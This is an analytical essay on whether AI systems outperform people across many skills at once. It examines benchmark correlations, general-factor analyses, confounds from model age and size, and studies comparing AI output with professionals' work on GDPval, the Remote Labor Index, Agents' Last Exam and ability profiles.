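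Stein's paradox is better evidence for a high average across tasks than for excellence on every task. Suppose nine of ten quantities are 0 and the tenth is 4, and each measurement has an expected squared error of 1. The usual pooled method, the James–Stein estimator, lowers the expected total error from 10 to about 7.2. The error on each of the nine falls to about 0.5, but the error on the tenth rises to about 2.9. By analogy, a system that learns many fields together could do better on average but worse in an unusual field. However, AI training differs from this simple problem, and a large enough model may be able to treat the unusual field separately.

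Trade-offs between objectives could also persist. Developers may want a system to be fast, cheap, cautious and original, but training for one of these can worsen another. The paper stresses conflicts with security. More varied training data make harmful or private material harder to find and remove, and more parameters make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Because of such conflicts, a developer could leave out a field or restrict a system's use in it, even if the system could learn it well.

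The authors therefore recommend building complex systems from specialised modules, each with a clear purpose and only the access it needs. But economic incentives can favour integration. A company may prefer to do work itself if a contract with an outside supplier is hard to specify, and software users often value products that work together. The authors also note that overspecialised work bores people and harms their health, while algorithms presumably do not have this problem, which removes one reason to limit specialisation.

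The rarity argument depends on whether specialised products require specialised models. A developer could sell a legal assistant, an engineering tool and a security tool that all run the same general model with different instructions and permissions. Customers would see three specialised products, although one model could do the work of all three.

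## Evidence from comparisons among AI systems

If one general model can do the work of several specialised products, the same models should rank near the top in law, engineering and security. Researchers check this by scoring many models on many *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They measure how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on the others, much as psychologists do with people's scores on mental tests.

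### Models as test-takers

The data form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, then looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain them. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In *factor analysis*, the researcher tries to explain only the part of each score that is shared with other benchmarks.

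Even a random grid of numbers yields components, so researchers need a rule for deciding which to keep. In *parallel analysis*, they generate random grids of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than nearly all of those from the random grids.

The percentages from these methods are easy to misread. If *k* benchmarks all correlate at ρ, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

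(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*

If five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first factor explains 60% of their total variance. It explains 20% even if they are uncorrelated. Some studies instead report a factor's share of the *common* variance, which excludes variance specific to one benchmark. That share can be 100% when the correlation ρ is only 0.3. The average correlation between benchmarks is therefore a better guide than either share to which column of the one-factor table applies.

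### One large factor

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed how 29 language models from 2020 to early 2023 performed on 27 tasks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), an early sign that improving one ability can weaken another. The factor model fitted the data poorly, which they attributed to the small sample.

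Ilić and Gignac followed in 2024 with a study of 591 models on 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that they found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), that factor explained about 66% of the variance.

Later studies also found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among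 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

Zhu used a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. On 6 July 2026, 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance and was the only one that parallel analysis kept.

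| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Average correlation | Largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | varies by pair | 17 | 0.73 (median) | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | about 0.88 (implied) | 90% of total variance |
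| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79.4% of total variance |

For tests, these correlations don't support the claim, made by the critic of the rarity argument, that skills go together far more in AI systems than in people. The PISA results implied correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 between school subjects. The contrast is with people's work after they specialise, where performance in two occupations would correlate at just 0.10 to 0.26 if it shared only general ability. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work, including GDPval, a set of tasks from many occupations, and a test of banking customer service. These four correlate with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. The models that do best on exams therefore also tend to do best on simulated work, which is some evidence that training does not make AI systems specialise in the way that careers make people specialise.

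However, few benchmarks measure the skills that the argument's eight areas require. Epoch AI sorts its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". A high correlation among scores on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model good at coding would also be good at running a large organisation.

### Smaller factors

Systems of similar general ability may excel at different things, and smaller components can reveal this even when the first component is large. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variance, and the second is only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at computer use and office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 is among the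 five lowest.

Epoch AI uses this result to ask why models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve across the board because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve them all. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and office tasks and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

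Developers could build an all-rounder in either world. In the contingent world it would cost more to build, and they could choose to leave some fields out, as titotal expects them to do with skills outside a system's main job.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components are larger than random data would produce. Zhu's study shows that other factors can still carry information when one factor explains most of the variance. Zhu hid each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%.

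The three factors lowered the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a small improvement but unlikely to be chance. They also gave better predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra structure is not limited to professional work. But these results came from linear prediction methods. The average score did better than the three factors with methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the professional benchmarks less well.

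Krakauer argues that there is much more specialisation beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, he found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. That average is not evidence of specialisation. Removing the first component from five equally correlated benchmarks that have nothing else in common leaves correlations of exactly −0.25, because a model that scores above its own average on one benchmark must score below it on others.

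The remaining correlations suggest two clusters of skills, though they come from only 19 models. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80.

Krakauer also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, and suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. But he required only five models with scores on both tests to include a pair. With five models, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89. MMLU-Pro scores also exist only for later models, which vary less in general ability than the full set.

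Haznitrama and colleagues found a more interesting exception when they adapted three psychological tests for ten models. Overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion test, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.6. Still, the general factor describes the tests researchers have chosen, and performance on a less familiar task might not follow it.

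### Pooling old and new models

Most of these studies mix models released years apart, which can make unrelated abilities look closely linked. Suppose ten old models average 30% on each of two benchmarks and ten new ones average 70%. If scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of 5 points, their correlation across all twenty models is still 0.94.

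The general rule is simple. If release date accounts for a share *d* of the variance on both benchmarks, and what remains correlates at *r*, the pooled correlation is

*d* + (1 − *d*)*r*

In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. If it accounted for 60% on every benchmark, scores on any two benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.6 across all models, even if they were uncorrelated among models of the same age.

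After Krakauer removed each benchmark's time trend, the average correlation among the five benchmarks was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. He gives the average correlation before the adjustment as 0.82, but that is also his average for a different set of eight benchmarks. A 90% share for five benchmarks with nearly equal weights implies an average correlation of about 0.88, and the rule gives the same figure for *d* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.71.

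Zhu finds that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor (*R*² = 0.505). Adjusting for date lowers that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The drop is 24 points when the data have one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting. Parallel analysis still keeps a single factor after the adjustment.

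Model size causes a similar problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 tasks on a public leaderboard of language models. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicts. In the one-factor model, this drop would lower the share of language models in the top 10% on every one of eight tasks from about 0.7% to 0.2%.

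Kearns also argues that the dominant factor, which accounts for 72% of the common variance, is largely a stand-in for size. When he added size to the model and rescaled the scores, two factors replaced it, accounting for 41% and 36%. But the rescaling seems to explain most of that change, because the same rescaled scores gave shares of 41% and 37% without size in the model.

Comparing only models released close together avoids pooling older and newer models, but leaves few to compare. Krakauer reports that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for four released after September 2024, which he reads as a sign of growing specialisation. But with only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component with a share of around 60% by chance.

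Zhu points out that removing the time trend also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training. The pooled correlation is therefore the relevant one for whether future models will improve on today's at most tasks. The rarity argument concerns rivals that exist at the same time, so the adjusted correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 suit it better. At those values, between 0.2% and a little over 1% of systems would be in the top 10% on each of eight tasks. Such systems would be rare, but even the lower figure is about 200,000 times the share expected if performance on each task were independent.

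### Gaps that correlation leaves out

A correlation among AI systems also doesn't show how they compare with workers. Suppose three systems score −2, −1 and 0 on task A, in standard deviations from the average worker, and +1, +2 and +3 respectively on task B. The correlation between the tasks is 1, but no system beats the average worker on both, because the best one only matches that worker on task A.

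The opposite can happen too. If the three systems score 5, 6 and 7 on one task and 7, 5 and 6 on another, the correlation between their scores is −0.5, but all three would still outperform more than 99.9% of workers on both tasks.

A system's standing on a task, relative to workers, can be written as *A* + *B* + *E*, where *A* is the system's general strength, *B* is how well AI systems as a group do on that task compared with workers, and *E* is what is particular to this system on this task. The correlation between tasks across systems depends only on *A* and *E*, because *B* is the same for every system. But how much one system's standing varies from task to task depends on *B* and *E*.

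If the standard deviations of *A*, *B* and *E* are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, the scatter is about 1.6, although the correlation of 0.8 looks like evidence of even ability. By the earlier formula, a system would need a level of about 5.3 for a 50% chance of reaching the top 0.1% of workers on all eight tasks. A forecaster who overlooked *B* would put the required level at about 3.8.

On Raven's matrices, people averaged 81% with pictures and about 44% when Haznitrama and colleagues presented similar problems as text, whereas the models generally did better with text. A weakness with pictures that all models share would not lower the correlation between picture tasks and text tasks. High correlations therefore help the critic answer the claim that AI systems specialise as people do, but they can't show that any system outperforms workers across all skills.

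### Whether one system leads everywhere

The proponent ultimately argued that no single AI system will beat all people and all other AI systems in every area. A strong general factor does not refute this, because small differences between tasks can change which person or system ranks first.

In Zhu's results, predictions from a model's average score missed its score on a hidden professional benchmark by about 0.47 standard deviations. If general ability follows a bell curve, the best of 96 models is on average only about 0.36 standard deviations ahead of the second best. With independent prediction errors of 0.47 standard deviations, the best model would beat the second best on a given benchmark roughly 70% of the time, but on all of eight benchmarks only about 6% of the time. It would need a lead of about 0.9 standard deviations to have a 50% chance of winning all eight, even against a single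 rival.

Large leads have been unusual. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025, Epoch AI estimated their scores at 144.6 and 142.7, with overlapping 90% intervals.

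At the end of 2025, different companies led on different benchmarks. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, collected the companies' own figures. The table gives each company's best score:

| Benchmark | OpenAI (GPT-5.2) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5) | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 80.0% | 80.9% | 76.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.2% | 87% | 93.8% |
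| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | about 94% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 54.2% | 37.6% | 45.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 36.6% | 25.2% | 41.0% |

Anthropic's model came first in coding and last in everything else. The table slightly overstates how well the all-round models did, because OpenAI and Google each had two versions and it uses the better one for each benchmark.

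By late 2026 a single company claimed a much broader lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* put the September model at the top of most leaderboards, which is still short of all of them. The November results below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*:

| Benchmark | Date | Leader | Reported result |
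|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle environments) | September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work in several steps) | November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 9 points above GPT-6 Astra |
| Vals Science Index (biological data and simulated experiments) | November | GPT-6.2 Astra | a new high |
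| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal assignments) | November | Astra for Law | above GPT-6.2 Astra, which more than doubled Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate |
| GDPval v2 (long projects in finance, consulting and design) | November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra |

One general model leads in science, finance and office work, which is evidence against the proponent's expectation that specialised systems will perform best in each area. But this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because OpenAI ran or reported the November comparisons itself and designed GDPval v2. It also chose which benchmarks to announce, and had little reason to publicise any on which a rival was ahead.

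Some of the margins also depend on how the companies set up the tests. On Agents' Last Exam, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model had been used. The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead, because if Fable's score was close to the 59.3% that GPT-6 Astra had at launch, full marks on all nine would have added only about 3 points. But OpenAI's figures imply that Fable was 0.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra, so the wide lead on that test dates only from the November release.

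It is also unclear which system to credit. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a neutral setup and the 99.9% from one using OpenAI's own software. In law, the leader was Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI configured for lawyers. It could be counted as a separate, specialist agent or as the same model with different instructions, in which case one model won nearly everything in the table.

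In cybersecurity, one of the eight areas, a product may do much less than its underlying model can. According to Engadget, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor. But OpenAI built the model to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, so it might rank below a competent professional if judged by what it will do for an ordinary customer.

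None of these benchmarks tests whether a system can run a large organisation or win people over to a plan, so it remains unknown whether any system leads in all eight areas. But OpenAI claims leads in a wide enough range of them to make such a system easier to imagine than it was at the end of 2025.

### Counting copies as workers

The proponent's threshold was not first place but outperforming 99.9% of human and AI workers. Whether a system passes depends heavily on how many copies of each model count as workers. Take a pool with 1 billion people, and suppose that a copy outperforms only those members of the pool that are strictly worse at the task:

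| AI copies in the pool | Percentile of a system that beats every person | Percentile of a system that beats 90% of people |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the system | 100 | 90 |
| 10 million copies of the system | 99.0 | 89.1 |
| 1 billion copies of the system | 50 | 45 |
| One copy, plus 1 billion copies of a worse system | 100 | 95 |
| One copy, plus 99 billion copies of a worse system | 100 | 99.9 |

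The system has the same ability in every row of a column. With ties counted this way, just over a million copies of itself are enough to keep it below the 99.9th percentile. Copies of a better rival would lower its percentile in the same way. But a system that is outperformed by 100 million people can reach the 99.9th percentile if enough copies of an older, weaker model are running.

Counting a tie as half a win reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With 1 billion copies, the system that beats every person would then be at the 75th percentile instead of the 50th.

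Counting each model once has the opposite problem. The leaderboard that Zhu used listed 548 configurations, so rival systems would have almost no effect on a percentile that combined them with a billion people. If the configurations were ranked only against one another, none could outperform 99.9% of the group, since even a sole leader would beat 547 out of 548, or 99.8%. A forecaster can avoid both problems by reporting, for each task, the share of human workers the system outperforms and the number of rival models that outperform it.

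## Evidence from comparisons of AI with workers

Several research groups have tested AI systems on work that people do for pay. Most compare a system's output with one professional's, or ask experienced workers whether the output is good enough to use. Neither method directly measures what percentage of workers the system outperforms. The results range from failure on most projects to success on most tasks.

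### Blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own past work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). A typical task is to produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which takes a professional about seven hours.

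Other experts in the same occupation then saw the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. OpenAI used 220 tasks for these comparisons, five from each occupation. In the first results, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as at least as good as the professional's, the highest share of any model. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model reached roughly 74%.

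Both figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports a win rate without ties, which can give a different impression. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is level with the professionals, but it scores 60% when ties count as successes.

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. Part of that gap may come from differences between the occupations that produce slides and those that produce plain text.

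### What a win rate says about rank

If each professional's work never varied in quality and graders never made mistakes, a system's win rate against randomly chosen professionals would equal the percentage of them it outperforms. A 50% win rate would put it at the median, and a 74% win rate would put it at the 74th percentile. It would have to win 90% of the time to be in the top 10%, and 99.9% of the time to be in the top 0.1%.

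The quality of a worker's output varies from piece to piece, which pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 among professionals, and the quality of each professional's work varies around their skill with the same standard deviation. If the system's work varies as much as theirs, a system at the 90th percentile of skill would win only 77% of comparisons, and one that won 74% would be near the 87th percentile.

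Mistakes by graders can also lower a strong system's win rate. Two human graders agreed on only 71% of GDPval comparisons. If there were no ties and every verdict had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 18%. Even a system better than every professional would then win only about 82% of the time. Graders probably disagree mostly about close pairs, so a far better system could win more often. Still, a system might belong in the top 10% and never reach a 90% win rate.

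An average can also hide large differences between occupations, although it sets some limits. Since each of the 44 occupations has equal weight, a score of 74% means that the model exceeded 50% in at least 22 of them and reached 90% in at most 36, and possibly in none. Five tasks per occupation are too few to reliably count the occupations in which it reached 90%. If a model had a 70% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on all five in about 7 of the 44 occupations by luck.

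### A rank that fell from the 90th percentile to the 48th

OpenAI required GDPval's professionals to have at least four years' experience and a record of recognition or promotion. A system that only matched them might therefore outperform well over half of the people in an occupation. The bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, is a past example of how much the comparison group matters.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of people taking a simulated bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile fitted people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, so they scored lower than test-takers in general. He estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

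| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | near the 90th | – |
| July test-takers | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's score on the whole exam is the same in every row. Among people who passed, that score is close to the median, but GPT-4's essays are worse than those of most new lawyers. Even the last row compares GPT-4 with people at the start of their careers, on an exam rather than on legal work.

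### Whole freelance projects

GDPval gives the system a complete description of a single task. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 whole projects that people were paid to do. The projects come mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork and cover fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

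A system passes a project if its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Three people evaluate each result, and the majority decides. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree just as often.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Evaluators found corrupted files in about 18% of the AI submissions and missing parts in about 36%, including a video that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

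The scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects (38 of 240), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. These models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the figures may understate what the best systems can now do.

Some of the increase came from better conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project and could use over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work before they submitted it. Fable 5 also had a $150 budget per project, three times that of the other two models, because it costs more to run.

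The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models correctly but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that the human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems still have difficulty operating 3D software.

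Fable 5's pass rate of 15.8% combines results from many fields, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 ranks near the 16th percentile of freelancers in each one. In the first round, the few successes were concentrated in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. A system could match professionals consistently in a sixth of the fields, fail completely in the rest, and have about the same pass rate.

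### Usable work and superior work

Workers are much more favourable when they judge whether a piece of text is usable. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI work on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. For each example of a task, they had five of 41 language models produce a response. People with relevant job experience then rated the responses from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them:

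| Standard met without any edits | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better (7 to 9) | 60% |
| At least the quality of an average worker (8 or 9) | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% |

The 27% figure is the relevant one for whether a model outperforms workers, since the 60% figure is about whether it can do a task acceptably. Even the 27% figure compares the model only with the average worker, and the scale has no higher rating for work in the top 10% or the top 0.1%.

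These figures are averages across all 41 models, including small and older ones. The best models met the minimally sufficient standard on about 60% of hour-and-a-half tasks in mid-2024 and on over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The choice of tasks probably raises the results. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which excludes work where models would be useless. The evaluators also judged the responses against their own idea of an average worker rather than against a colleague's work on the same task.

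Success rates at the minimally sufficient standard differ surprisingly little between occupations, ranging from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks include only the text-based parts of the job. These rates don't show whether the models perform evenly across tasks, because each is an average over many tasks. A 60% rate could mean a 60% chance of success on every task, or certain success on 60% of tasks and certain failure on the others.

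### Specialist projects with automatic marking

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the hardest work in these studies. Its 1,490 tasks, in 55 fields, come from projects that had taken specialists days or weeks. For most tasks, a program compares the system's work with a specialist's reference, for example by measuring the distance between two 3D surfaces. A system passes a task only if it gets full marks. In November, OpenAI claimed a wide lead on the exam for GPT-6.2 Astra.

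In the June 2026 paper, the best overall result came from GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model operate a computer. It passed 24.0% of the public tasks, which Sun and colleagues group into three tiers:

| Tier | Tasks | Full passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

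No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents often improvised scripts when the work called for specialist software.

Later scores are much higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% at launch, and OpenAI's comparisons imply about 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. However, those scores cover 122 tasks, which is also the combined size of the two easier tiers, so they may leave out the hardest tasks. They may also be average scores rather than full-pass rates. On the two easier tiers, GPT-5.5 already averaged about 52% but fully passed only about 31% of tasks.

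GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored high and low in much the same fields. Average scores were roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. The education tasks may be harder, so these scores don't establish that the models are weak at education compared with workers. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to other professionals under the same conditions.

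### Why the results differ

| Study | Work | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Text-based tasks, mostly 1 to 10 hours | Usable without edits | 60%, averaged over 41 models |
| GDPval | Self-contained documents and files, about 7 hours on average | At least as good as a professional's | about 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours on average | As good as a professional's and acceptable to a client | 15.8% |
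| Agents' Last Exam | Specialist projects, often days or weeks | Full marks | 24.0% in June 2026 |

The best pass rate is much lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, and the length of the work probably explains only part of the gap. Remote Labor Index projects take people about 29 hours on average, roughly four times as long as GDPval tasks. But Mertens and colleagues found that success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took people ten times as long, and among Remote Labor Index projects it didn't fall with length at all. Models can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

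The kind of work seems to matter more. Language models learn mainly from text, and Mertens and colleagues tested them on text tasks. Many Remote Labor Index projects instead require a system to look at or listen to what it has made, notice what is wrong and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to systems' inability to do this, particularly in architecture, games and websites.

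Pass rates are also much lower when a single serious fault is enough to reject a project. Suppose a project has 20 parts, and a client rejects it if any part is wrong. A system that gets each part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete only 36% of such projects. Agents' Last Exam shows the same effect in its easiest tier, where GPT-5.5's average score was 64.7% but it got full marks on only 38.1% of tasks.

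GDPval also gives models all the information they need, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the models did worse with less context. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI systems could do whole digital jobs.

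The ranking of the models also changes from test to test. GPT-5.5's best result on Agents' Last Exam was 24.0% and Claude Fable 5's was 22.0%, but Fable 5 passed two and a half times as many Remote Labor Index projects as GPT-5.5. Differences in agent software and budgets may explain part of this.

These results are compatible, since the same system could write a usable report most of the time, match a professional on a well-described spreadsheet task and fail at most animation projects. But a forecaster who used only one of the studies would misjudge how systems perform across many skills.

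### Human groups on a capability scale

Another approach places people and AI systems on a single scale. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers developed a statistical model that estimates one ability for each AI model and one difficulty for each benchmark, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were AI models, using human scores from earlier studies:

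| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Average person | 0.55 |

On this scale, which differs from the ECI's, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54, the same as a domain expert. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

The values for humans are based on little evidence. Most groups had scores on only two to four benchmarks. The figure for top performers, for example, depends on one mathematician with three olympiad gold medals and the top player on a geography test. Skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test on which guessing would give 25%. The test's makers kept questions that most non-specialists got wrong, which partly explains the low score.

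The scale also leaves out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense and other things that people find easy. The Policy Lab removed them because the questions that are hard for people were not the ones that are hard for AI models. With all 38 included, average people ranked above domain experts, mostly because of missing data. Average people had scores on the tests that were easy for people but hard for AI models, and hardly any scores on difficult science.

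Removing those benchmarks is reasonable for comparing technical knowledge, and the Policy Lab limits its claims to technical and scientific skills. But it excluded them partly because AI models were unusually weak on them, so for a claim about all skills, removing them leaves out the most important evidence against AI systems. If a system were certain to pass the 30 remaining benchmarks and had an independent 50% chance of passing each of the eight excluded ones, its chance of passing all 38 would be one in 256.

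The same data are also good evidence against the rarity argument. On GPQA Diamond, specialists scored 70% to 81% on questions in their own field, while highly educated non-specialists scored 22%. The leading models of late 2025 scored 87% to 94% across biology, physics and chemistry. At least on this exam, an AI system can outperform specialists in several sciences at once, though the rarity argument is right that this is unusual for a person.

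### Ability profiles and weak points

A profile of abilities can show the weaknesses that a single number hides. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divide artificial general intelligence into ten abilities, based on the theory of human intelligence that grew out of Carroll's work. A score of 100% on every ability corresponds to a well-educated adult. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses these scores for GPT-5:

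| Ability | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% |
| General knowledge | 90% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70% |
| Hearing | 60% |
| Working memory | 50% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% |
| Vision | 40% |
| Speed | 30% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% |

The average is 58%, up from 27% for GPT-4. Fourati objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. His alternative is the generalised mean of the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

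[(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula gives the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores) at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

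Fourati considers what would happen if a future model raised the score for storing memories from 0% to 30% and changed nothing else:

| | Storage at 0% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 55% |
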